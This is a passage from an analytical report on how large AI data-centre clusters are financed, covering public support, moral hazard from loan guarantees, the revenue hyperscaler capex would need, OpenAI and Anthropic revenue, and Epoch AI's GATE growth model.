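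Regulatory help costs the Treasury little. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) class a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November as a covert bailout. They follow a legal scholar who distinguishes overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser rules. They also say that the Securities and Exchange Commission effectively exempted some data-centre debt from important rules, making it easier to package and sell. If so, the exemption may have helped the SPVs described earlier more than the abandoned guarantee would have, because it lets more investors buy their debt. But calling a faster permit a bailout is a stretch, since it helps a sound project as much as a failing one.

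### Japan's money and Europe's gigafactories

The largest case of public support for a single site is the 10 GW campus in Ohio that OpenAI leased from SoftBank's SB Energy. Japan has committed $33 billion to a gas power project there under a trade agreement that lowered US tariffs, according to Mint's *A $250 billion AI boost?*. The money is part of Japan's 2025 pledge to invest $550 billion. The US government controls the power, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has helped decide which company gets it. The campus is also on federal land, which helps it avoid permitting delays and local opposition.

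If the plant supplies the whole campus, it costs $3.3 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a plant for the model cluster, with cooling and electrical losses included, would cost about $9 billion. The cluster's owner would not have to raise that money, but would presumably still pay for the electricity. The owner would also depend on the government for power.

OpenAI looked for a private guarantor for the rest of the Ohio project. Nvidia was discussing guarantees of about $250 billion for the lease and construction debt, with the chips to be financed separately. Horowitz notes in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that Nvidia's latest accounts put its maximum exposure on all guarantees at $118 billion. The full $250 billion was therefore presumably not in force by then.

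The European Union's plans are smaller. In 2025, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, large public-private data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At the earlier figure of $4 million per 72-chip rack, one gigafactory's chips and servers would cost about $5.6 billion, less than a tenth of the model cluster's $65 billion. The fund could help European developers get started, but at recent exchange rates it would pay for less than a quarter of one model cluster.

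### What a national project could fund

A government could also pay for the whole cluster and own it. Altman suggested in November 2025 that governments might build their own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, according to SpaceDaily.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could buy if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on two earlier projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak. The same share of GDP in 2025 would be about $122 billion a year. NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme was 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to about $244 billion a year in 2025. Spending $122 billion a year would pay for one model cluster annually, and $244 billion would pay for two, with some money left over.

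They then calculate the largest training run that three years of Apollo-scale spending could support:

FLOP = 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2

The 0.8 is the share of spending that goes to hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips giving 30% more speed per dollar each year. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar, and 8.64 million is the number of seconds in 100 days. The chips achieve 40% of their top speed, and a less precise number format doubles that speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, slightly more than the largest training run that Epoch AI expects in 2030. Spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would give half as much.

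Berg and Ho's second method pools the AI chips that US companies were on course to buy anyway. It gives about 3 × 10^29 FLOP from the equivalent of 27 million H100s, using 7.4 GW of power. Their final estimate is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027.

The estimate assumes strong political support and three straight years of peak-level spending, and it omits the effect of such large orders on chip prices. The share of spending it assigns to hardware also looks high. At the model cluster's 65%, the Apollo-scale run would be just under 10^29 FLOP. A war over Taiwan might make a national project more likely but also cut off its supply of chips.

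Amazon and Alphabet now each expect to spend more in 2026 than a Manhattan-scale project would in a year, so a national project would make a bigger difference by pooling chips than by adding money. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year, half of the two years they expected the whole project to gain. However, the hyperscalers would have to hand over chips they use to serve customers, and their lenders are counting on the income from those customers.

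### Whether the public should take the risk

OpenAI argues for support on grounds of security, the wider economy and competition with China. The security argument is strongest for purchase commitments. A government that needs advanced models for cyber defence needs somewhere to run them, and Lehane is right that new computing capacity takes much longer to build than new models. That is a good reason for the government to rent capacity, but not for taxpayers to guarantee a cluster that mostly serves private customers.

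The economic argument for government support rests on spillovers, which are benefits to people who neither own the cluster nor pay for it. OpenAI claims, based on its own analysis, that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to US GDP over three years. Even if that is right, a subsidy may not cause much extra building, because private investors are already spending at nearly that rate worldwide. OpenAI also estimated that its plans alone would need 20% of the country's existing workers in some skilled trades. If electricians are that scarce, part of any subsidy will go into higher construction costs.

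Lehane's evidence on China is about electricity. China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States. That is a stronger argument for government help with power stations and transmission lines than for help with buying chips.

Warren's main objection is that shareholders would keep the profits while the public paid for the losses. A guarantee can also cause moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Suppose a developer puts $10 billion into a $100 billion cluster and borrows $90 billion with a free government guarantee. The cluster has an equal chance of being worth $140 billion or $40 billion. Ignoring interest:

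| | Cluster worth $140B | Cluster worth $40B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$40B | −$10B | +$15B |
| Taxpayer | nothing | −$50B | −$25B |
| Together | +$40B | −$60B | −$10B |

The project loses money on average, yet its shareholders want to build it because of the guarantee. Without it, lenders would charge enough interest to cover their expected losses, and the developer would probably drop the project. Warren accepts that guarantees and tax credits can be useful. The government could reduce the incentive to build such projects by requiring more equity, charging a fee or taking a share of the profits.

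Horowitz, a conservative commentator, argues that each public commitment to the AI industry makes it harder for Washington to let companies fail later. If lenders expect a rescue, they will charge too little interest even without a formal guarantee.

Bond prices suggest that lenders don't expect government support for the weakest companies. CoreWeave pays far more on its unsecured bonds than stronger borrowers do, and Horowitz cites a price of 1,314 basis points for insurance against its default, or about $1.3 million a year to insure $10 million of its debt. In October, US Treasury Secretary Bessent played down the strain on neoclouds such as CoreWeave, saying they were only a small part of the AI industry, according to Bnews' *Bộ trưởng Tài chính Mỹ trấn an lo ngại*.

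Sacks's argument that other developers would replace a failed one is convincing for a single company, but weaker if several fail together, which could happen because they share suppliers and lenders. A rescue would still face opposition from both parties. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that leading House Democrats drafted a resolution in October against bailing out companies or financial institutions that AI losses had pushed towards collapse. Democrats will control Congress from January, according to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer. Even if the government did step in, it might protect banks and electricity customers but not a cluster's bondholders.

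## Checking the spending against the revenue it needs

Without a government guarantee, a cluster's investors get their money back only if customers pay enough for what it produces. The amount customers have to pay each year is:

required revenue = annual capital charge on assets in service / share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other costs

The model cluster's annual capital charge is $16.9 billion at a 7% return and $19.8 billion at 11%. If half of its revenue is left to cover that charge, the cluster has to bring in $34 billion to $40 billion a year, which is about the revenue OpenAI expects from all its customers in 2026. If the servers last four years instead of six, the revenue needed at a 7% return rises from $34 billion to $45 billion.

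Anthropic's accounts support the assumption that half of revenue goes to capital. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, which makes the share 59%. Some of that money pays for suppliers' electricity. In the model cluster, capital makes up 85% to 92% of the combined cost of capital and electricity, so about half of Anthropic's revenue probably goes to capital. Anthropic roughly breaks even at that level, but OpenAI's costs are about twice its revenue.

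An owner that only rents out computing needs less revenue, because its tenant pays the researchers and salespeople. The model cluster's owner would need $18 billion to $23 billion a year in rent to cover capital and electricity. Anyone applying the test therefore has to decide whether to count the owner's revenue or the tenant's.

### The revenue behind $5.3 trillion of spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $1.1 trillion on capex in the past five years, and analysts at banks and brokers expect, on average, another $5.3 trillion by 2030, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). These forecasts can change quickly.

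The model cluster's annual capital charge is 17% to 20% of its cost. At those rates, the charge on $5.3 trillion is $0.9 trillion to $1.05 trillion a year. If half of revenue is left to cover that charge, customers have to pay $1.8 trillion to $2.1 trillion a year.

The bill grows well before 2030. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives similar forecasts year by year:

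| Year | Capex | Total since the start of 2026 | Yearly revenue needed by year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.78T | $0.78T | $0.26–0.31T |
| 2027 | $1.1T | $1.9T | $0.63–0.74T |
| 2028 | $1.2T | $3.1T | $1.0–1.2T |
| 2029 | $1.1T | $4.2T | $1.4–1.7T |
| 2030 | $1.2T | $5.4T | $1.8–2.1T |

(The last two columns are arithmetic and treat equipment as working by the end of the year in which the company pays for it.)

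These sums overstate what AI has to earn, because the five companies also buy warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. A rough correction is to assume that without the AI boom, the companies would have kept spending $154 billion a year, as they did in 2023. That leaves about $4.5 trillion for AI and lowers the target to between $1.5 trillion and $1.8 trillion. Some equipment bought in 2030 will also not be working until 2031.

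But the $5.3 trillion also leaves out a lot of spending. The companies spent about $660 billion in 2024 and 2025, and much of the equipment they bought will still need to generate revenue in 2030. The figure also excludes neoclouds, SpaceX, Chinese companies and state-backed projects. Goldman Sachs estimates that the whole industry could invest $7.6 trillion, according to investingLive (2026), which would require $2.6 trillion to $3.0 trillion of revenue a year (arithmetic). Goldman's forecast for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is also $5.3 trillion, but without Oracle. Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* forecasts even higher spending, with more than $3 trillion going to data centres worldwide in 2030, nearly double what the firm expected in January 2026.

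About $2 trillion a year is a reasonable working target for the five hyperscalers, since the corrections partly cancel out.

### Why published estimates differ

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia made an early version of this calculation in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* explains his method. He took Nvidia's annualised revenue and doubled it, because chips are about half of a data centre's cost. He then doubled the result so that the companies using the computing could earn a 50% gross margin. The revenue needed came to $600 billion a year. Even with generous guesses for technology companies' AI revenue, he found that it fell $500 billion short.

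Cahn compared one year's revenue with the full price of the equipment bought in one year, although that equipment lasts for several years. His $600 billion implies data centres costing about $300 billion. At a 7% return, the formula above gives a required revenue of about $100 billion a year for those data centres, or $600 billion over six years. Cahn's yearly figure would be about right after six years of spending at that rate, but was too high for an industry that had only just started to build.

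The consultancy Bain instead uses a ratio, with capex at a quarter of revenue. *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) assumes capex of $500 billion a year, which cloud companies could sustain with $2 trillion of annual revenue. Even if companies moved all their on-premise IT budgets to the cloud and reinvested the savings they expected from AI, revenue would still fall $800 billion short.

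A year later, Bain expected yearly spending to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, and the same ratio gave $6 trillion of revenue. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* lists where Bain thinks it could come from:

| Source of revenue by 2031 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $0.2–0.4T |
| Business software and services | $1.0–1.4T |
| New forms of search and advertising | $0.1–0.2T |
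| Self-driving vehicles, drones and logistics | $0.4T |
| Robots and simulations | $0.9T |
| New products, such as drugs and materials | $2.7T |

The first two rows, which cover existing kinds of service, add up to at most $1.8 trillion. The largest row is more like the amount still needed to reach the total than a forecast. Business Standard's *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres* reports Bain's view that sustainable funding would require adding about 1% to annual global economic growth.

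Bain's ratio indicates how much of its revenue a cloud company can comfortably reinvest, which is a stricter test than whether the equipment pays for itself. A company that reinvests more than a quarter of its revenue can still earn a good return if investors are willing to wait. Spending $1.5 trillion a year for six years would put $9 trillion of assets in service, which would need $3.0 trillion to $3.6 trillion of revenue a year by the formula above.

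JPMorgan's estimate is much lower. According to Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*, the bank calculated in November 2025 that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year, forever, or $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan raised its estimate of the investment from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion in June. If the November calculation also used about $5.1 trillion, a 10% return would take $510 billion a year and leave only $140 billion for everything else. Replacing the servers every six years would alone cost about $550 billion a year (own calculation). The $650 billion is therefore probably closer to the profit investors need than to the total customers would have to pay.

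The research firm Gartner published the newest estimate in October 2026. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) reports that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover capital spending and financing and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion to reach them. Both figures are totals for the whole period, so they are not directly comparable with Bain's $6 trillion a year.

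Gartner seems to expect owners to recover nearly all their spending by the end of 2030, when the newest chips will have been in use only briefly. If owners instead recover the cost over the equipment's life at a 12% return, they would need about $3.1 trillion by the end of 2030. This is our calculation, and it assumes that spending rises steadily from $1 trillion in 2026 to almost $2 trillion in 2030, roughly as Gartner expects. Gartner's $3.6 trillion would cover that and most of the electricity, so the $4.9 trillion gap is less alarming than it looks. But $3.6 trillion is the most Gartner expects, and the equipment would still have to earn money for years after 2030.

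| Estimate | Revenue needed | Spending behind it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2024 | $600B a year | about $300B, in one year | equipment pays for itself in a year |
| Bain, 2025 | $2T a year | $500B a year | capex is a quarter of revenue |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | $650B a year | about $5T through 2030 | 10% return forever |
| Bain, 2026 | $6T a year by 2031 | $1.5T a year | capex is a quarter of revenue |
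| Gartner, 2026 | $8.5T in total through 2030 | about $7T | 12% return, most costs recovered by 2030 |
| Formula above | $1.8–2.1T a year by 2030 | $5.3T | half of revenue left for capital |

### Counting each dollar once

Adding the AI laboratories' sales to those of the cloud companies overstates AI revenue, because many customers buy Claude through a cloud account. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts these sales at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In 2025, the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

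Suppose a bank buys $100 of Claude through Amazon. Anthropic counts $100 of revenue and pays Amazon a $16 fee. If Anthropic also spends $57 on computing, all from Amazon, Amazon has $73 of revenue from the same sale. The two companies together report $173 in revenue, but the bank has paid only $100.

To avoid this, an analyst can add what final customers pay the laboratories to what customers other than the laboratories pay the cloud companies for AI. This total excludes the laboratories' own payments to the cloud companies. Those payments still matter to the cloud companies' lenders, but a laboratory can keep making them only if its customers or investors provide the money.

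Signed contracts have the same problem. Software Strategies Blog cites a Citi estimate that hyperscalers had about $1.7 trillion of unfulfilled orders at the end of June 2026, up 151% in a year. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft come to $269 billion, and OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon come to $388 billion by Bernstein's figures. If Citi's total includes all of these, Anthropic and OpenAI account for almost 40% of it. If it also includes OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, their share is more than half.

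### What the laboratories earn

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives Anthropic's revenue for the second and third quarters and for the first nine months of 2026, so subtracting the two quarters from the nine-month total gives first-quarter revenue. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and its growth of roughly 50%. ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses* gives revenue growth of 18% for the second quarter.

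| Revenue in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.7B | $11.6B | $17.0B |
| OpenAI | $5.7B | $6.7B | $10.0B |
| Together | $10.4B | $18.2B | $27.0B |
| Growth on the previous quarter | — | 76% | 48% |

(OpenAI's first two quarters, the totals and the combined growth rates are arithmetic.)

Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the comparison is rough.

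OpenAI told investors that its annual revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, which is only $40 billion a year, but both figures could be right if sales rose quickly during the quarter. Another report put the run rate at $70 billion. September alone would then have brought in $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion, which seems unlikely unless the report defined run rate differently.

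OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Exame. To reach the 2026 figure, it needs about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, 26% more than in the third. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third, and $58 billion if revenue grows as fast as it did in the third. The two companies' combined revenue should therefore be around $90 billion this year.

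### How fast revenue has to grow

| Share of the $1.8–2.1 trillion that comes from the two laboratories' customers | Their revenue in 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1.8–2.1T | 2.1–2.2× |
| Half | $0.9–1.05T | 1.8× |
| A quarter | $0.45–0.53T | 1.5–1.6× |

(All arithmetic, starting from $90 billion in 2026.)

Recent growth was much faster than any of these rates. The two laboratories earned roughly $18 billion in revenue in 2025 and are on course for about five times that in 2026. Even the third quarter's growth of 48% would compound to almost fivefold in a year, while the growth required in the first row is only 21% or 22% a quarter.

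But Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and forecasts for the end of the year differ. PYMNTS reports that investors have cut their forecasts to about $74 billion, presumably as a run rate, which would be only 9% above the third quarter's pace. ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* cites Reuters reporting that the run rate would pass $100 billion. The growth needed for the first row is well above the lower forecast and well below the higher one.

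The companies' longer-term plans fit the second row best. OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $350 billion for 2030, ten times its forecast for 2026. That means average growth of 1.8 times a year, but growth is fastest in 2027 and only about 1.5 times a year after that. Anthropic's target of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028 implies growth of 1.8 to 2.0 times a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that it will need $1 trillion a year in revenue within a few years, according to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question hanging over AI*. To reach that by 2030, Anthropic would have to slightly more than double its revenue every year.

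If both laboratories grow as fast as OpenAI expects to, their customers will pay about $900 billion in 2030. The hyperscalers would need about as much again from other sources. Gartner expects companies to spend $174 billion that year renting cloud computing designed for AI, and some of that may come from the laboratories. Most of the rest would have to come from advertising, the hyperscalers' own AI products and ordinary cloud services.

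Amazon believes its cloud division can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would almost double the division's sales. It also says customers who spend more on AI buy more of its ordinary services. This helps fill the gap, but part of the growth will be payments for computing from OpenAI and Anthropic, which shouldn't be counted twice.

Before 2030, AI revenue is likely to fall short of what the spending requires. The hyperscalers' spending will require at least $630 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2027. If OpenAI meets its forecast for that year and Anthropic reaches its 2028 target a year early, their combined revenue will be about $305 billion. The hyperscalers can cover the difference for a while with income from their older businesses, but neoclouds have no such businesses.

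The revenue needed to support a single cluster is much easier to earn. Half of the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2027 would cover the capital charges on three model clusters. The first $100 billion cluster could therefore pay for itself even if the industry had built too much, provided its tenant had not also promised the same revenue to other suppliers.

### What could break the growth

Prices are already falling. OpenAI has cut prices to win customers, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine office tasks, costs 50% less than two others in its range. If prices halve every year, usage has to grow fourfold a year for revenue to double each year. The world's installed compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so each unit of compute would have to handle about 1.5 times as much usage each year. That seems achievable.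 Meta, for example, expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Lower prices do more harm when costs don't fall with them. Suppose the model cluster has revenue of $34 billion and spends $17 billion of it on electricity, staff and other costs, leaving $17 billion to cover the capital charge. If a price war cuts prices by 20% and those other costs stay the same, revenue falls to about $27 billion and the amount left for investors falls by about 40%, to $10 billion.

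Competition makes such a price war more likely, and customers are free to switch. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed commitments with customers who can leave at any time. Most pay by use, so they can cut spending without cancelling anything. Customers who move from Claude to ChatGPT don't change the industry's total revenue, but they can leave one cluster half empty while another is full. This is a bigger risk for a lender to a single cluster than for someone who owns shares in all the hyperscalers.

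Anthropic's growth also relies heavily on existing customers spending more. Its net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers spend from one year to the next, was about 900% in September. Few companies can increase a budget ninefold two years in a row, so more of Anthropic's future growth will have to come from new customers.

Adoption may be too slow to generate the revenue needed, and consumers alone cannot provide it. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about 8.5% of whom pay. If all 1.2 billion paid $20 a month, they would bring in $288 billion a year, about a seventh of the $2 trillion target.

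Businesses therefore have to provide most of the money, and Barclays estimates that they spend 5% of their IT budgets on AI. That share has room to grow, but the first row of the growth table requires revenue to rise at least twentyfold by 2030, and a twentyfold increase from 5% would take the whole IT budget. Even allowing for consumer spending and growing budgets, companies would probably have to pay for AI with money they now spend on wages, or with income from products that don't exist yet.

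## Judging the argument that trillions of dollars a year would be justified

Total wages are far larger than IT budgets. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) estimate that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do most paid work, the companies selling it would be competing for a large part of that sum. The argument is that even a modest chance of winning it justifies spending trillions of dollars a year, whatever AI earns today. Anyone financing a $100 billion cluster has to decide how far to trust this argument, because it is the main reason investors might keep paying if revenue falls behind.

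### How GATE works

The most detailed version of the argument is a mathematical model by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, published as *GATE* (2025). It imagines a planner who runs the whole world economy and decides how much output people consume and how much goes into chips, AI research and other capital. The planner's aim is to make households' consumption over time as valuable as possible. The model runs in a loop:

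1. Investment buys computing. GATE counts "effective compute", which is the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. A better algorithm speeds up every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only new chips. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
2. The planner uses some of the computing to train AI models. Larger training runs produce models that can do more of the economy's tasks.
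3. The rest of the computing runs those models as "digital workers". They produce output together with human workers, capital and natural resources.
4. The planner reinvests part of the extra output in more computing and research.

The second step uses this formula, for training runs between B and T:

share of tasks automated = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log B) / (log T − log B)

Here s is the share of tasks already automated, C is the effective compute used in training, B is the level at which further automation begins, and T is the level at which AI can do every task. Suppose s is 10%, B is 10^30 FLOP and T is 10^36 FLOP. A training run of 10^33 FLOP is halfway between B and T on a logarithmic scale, so AI could do 55% of tasks. Each further tenfold increase in C would add 15 percentage points.

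Many economists expect the tasks that AI can't do to hold back growth. GATE allows for this by treating tasks as complements, so that extra work on one is a poor replacement for missing work on another. If digital workers were unlimited on the automated tasks, the economy's total labour input could still grow only this much:

| Share of tasks automated | If displaced workers move to other tasks | If they cannot move |
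|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

(All arithmetic, from GATE's production function at its default setting.)

Output would rise by less than labour input, because it also depends on capital and land. Partial automation is still worth a great deal. In the default simulation, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks.

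### Why the planner spends so much

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's post announcing the model, reports that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment for 2025 alone at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 30 times the Apollo programme's peak share of US GDP.

The planner spends this much mainly to get automation sooner. Suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year and is ten years away. Getting it a year earlier adds one more year of that income, which is worth about $31 trillion today at a 5% discount rate, so the planner would pay up to that amount now to save a year.

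That conclusion depends on several generous assumptions: enough computing can eventually automate every task, AI can do physical work without anyone having to pay for robots, GATE's planner knows in advance how much computing full automation takes, and training data never runs out. GATE also leaves out the delays in moving data between chips, which could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI expects the largest run of 2030 to be about 10^29 FLOP, so that limit could matter soon.

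In its announcement, Epoch AI calls the default spending of nearly $20 trillion a year unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23% world economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, but they think the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

Potlogea and Ho tested whether the spending would still be justified under more cautious assumptions. They first had the planner assume that research was only a tenth as effective, which barely changed investment in the first year. They then added a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and optimal investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

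Neither change tests the assumptions that matter most to an investor. The first reduces the apparent return on research, but the planner still counts the full benefit of the chips, including what customers gain. In the second, AI automates 30% of tasks even in the bad outcome, which could more than double the economy's labour input. A sceptic who expects far less automation would not accept that as the bad outcome.

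### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation shows what investors would have to believe. The prize is a yearly income that lasts forever:

value of the prize = yearly profit / discount rate

chance of success needed = spending / value of the prize

If world labour income is half of world GDP, it comes to $55 trillion a year. If AI's owners permanently captured 5% of it, they would earn $2.75 trillion a year. At a 10% discount rate, that income stream is worth $27.5 trillion today, so spending $5 trillion to get it makes sense if the chance of success is at least 18%.

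| Change to the example | Value of the prize | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $27.5T | 18% |
| Investors want 15% a year | $18.3T | 27% |
| Income starts five years later | $17.1T | 29% |
| Competition cuts the income by 10% every year | $13.8T | 36% |
| Owners capture 2% | $11.0T | 45% |
| Owners capture 2%, five years later | $6.8T | 73% |
| The same, with competition cutting the income by 10% a year | $3.4T | not worth $5T even if certain |

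(All arithmetic.)

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes that investors require a 15% return on AI equipment. Using that return raises the chance needed by less than lowering the capture rate from 5% to 2% does. No single change in the table makes the investment unjustified, but three together do, and they could easily happen together because a technology that arrives late gives rivals time to catch up.

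The example also treats the whole $2.75 trillion as profit. If it is revenue, and half goes on electricity, staff and other costs, $1.38 trillion is left. Replacing the servers every six years would cost another $0.54 trillion a year, assuming they make up 65% of the $5 trillion. That leaves $0.83 trillion of profit, which raises the required chance of success to 60%.

The bet is more attractive because investors don't have to commit all the money at once. If the first $1 trillion showed whether AI could do most paid work, and they spent the other $4 trillion only if it could, they would need just over a 4% chance of success. A failed attempt would also leave them with chips and models that still earn something. If those were worth $2 trillion, the chance needed to justify spending the full $5 trillion at once would fall from 18% to 12%.

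The investors who take this bet have to be shareholders. By the formula given earlier for a risky laboratory, a lender who was repaid only if the bet succeeded would have to charge about 480% interest on a one-year loan if the chance of success were 18%. Lenders will therefore want either a cluster that can repay them from ordinary revenue or a financially strong company that owes them the money even if the bet fails. Hyperscalers can make the bet with their shareholders' profits and still borrow cheaply.

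### How much of the value investors can keep

Competition will probably pass much of AI's value to customers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A laboratory can keep its prices up only by offering something its rivals can't yet match, so replacing $100 of wages might bring it only a few dollars. That makes 5% a more sensible assumption than 50%, even if AI does most of the work.

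GATE cannot show how large the share would be, because it has no competing firms, prices or interest rates. The GATE paper lists this as a significant limitation. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, accepts the planner as a reasonable starting point but wants to see how taxes, subsidies and spillovers would change the result. Private investors may spend too little because other people share the benefits of AI research. But the research can also endanger other people, in which case spending less might be better for society.

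Firms can also spend more than a planner would. Golub points out that when one winner takes most of the profit in a market, a firm may overinvest to strengthen its claim to a monopoly. Suppose five companies each believe they have a 40% chance of winning a market worth $5 trillion. Each would be willing to spend up to $2 trillion, so together they could spend $10 trillion on a $5 trillion prize. A race like this makes it easier to raise money for a cluster but harder to earn it back, and Wachter and Wachter think the current build-out is such a race.

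Faster spending also buys less computing per dollar. GATE includes adjustment costs, which are the extra costs of expanding faster than suppliers can manage, and has them rise more than quadratically with the pace of investment. Chip factories, for example, often take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production. The formula is:

cost compared with slow expansion = ((1 + x)^k − 1) / (k × x)

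Here x is the capacity added over the period in which suppliers can adjust, divided by existing capacity. With k at 3, the cost per chip works out to 2.3 times that of expanding slowly if suppliers add as much capacity as already exists, and 4.3 times if they add twice as much. Nobody knows the right value of k, and Golub describes the adjustment-cost assumptions as controversial. If costs rise more steeply than in GATE, much of an extra trillion dollars would go to chipmakers and electricians through higher prices, and the $100 billion spent on the model cluster would buy less computing power.

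Potlogea and Ho offer other reasons why investors spend so much less than the planner. Investors may expect regulation, heavy taxes on unusually high profits, or expensive robots for physical work. They may also be reluctant to act on a future so unlike the past. Potlogea and Ho cannot say which reason matters most, and they concede that investors may see a flaw in the model that the two of them have missed.

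### If the productivity gains are small

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI. In 2024 he estimated that it would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, according to Wachter and Wachter. Potlogea and Ho report that he forecasts a gain in US GDP of less than 2% over the same period.

A 2% gain in world GDP would be worth $2.2 trillion a year. If it built up evenly over ten years and then lasted, it would be worth about $15 trillion today at a 10% discount rate. To justify $5 trillion of spending, AI's owners would have to keep about a third of that as profit, even if none of the investments failed. This is not a strict limit, because owners could also gain at workers' expense without any rise in GDP. But if Acemoglu is right, spending trillions of dollars every year would almost certainly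 lose money.

Potlogea and Ho reply that they added the bottlenecks sceptics usually raise to a standard growth model and still found a large acceleration. With research spillovers, investor uncertainty and immobile workers, the world economy in the model grows 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated. GATE leaves out any effect of AI on other kinds of innovation, which would raise growth further. They argue that confidence in either extreme is hard to defend, and they don't claim that rapid growth is certain.

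That is a good answer to someone who thinks bottlenecks rule out fast growth, but a weaker one to Acemoglu, whose method starts from how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each. GATE instead assumes that enough computing eventually automates everything. Golub adds that the model fixes how far human and AI work depend on each other, though that relationship is likely to change as AI improves, and he suspects this makes many of the results fragile. The combined revenue expected for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is less than 0.1% of world GDP, which is compatible with both views.

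Wachter and Wachter try to infer AI's economic effect from the spending itself. They assume that in 2022, the five hyperscalers' $155 billion of capex only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. The companies are on course to spend about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027, which would pay for maintaining that stock and expanding it to 2.7 times its size. Firms that expect to break even would expand that much only if they thought the equipment had become 2.7 times as productive. With no further breakthroughs, this would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030, far more than Acemoglu expects.

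The calculation shows what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong. Telecommunications companies also believed in the fibre-optic networks they built in the late 1990s, but later demand did not justify many of them. A lender can't treat a borrower's spending as independent evidence that the spending will pay off.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of $1 trillion a year

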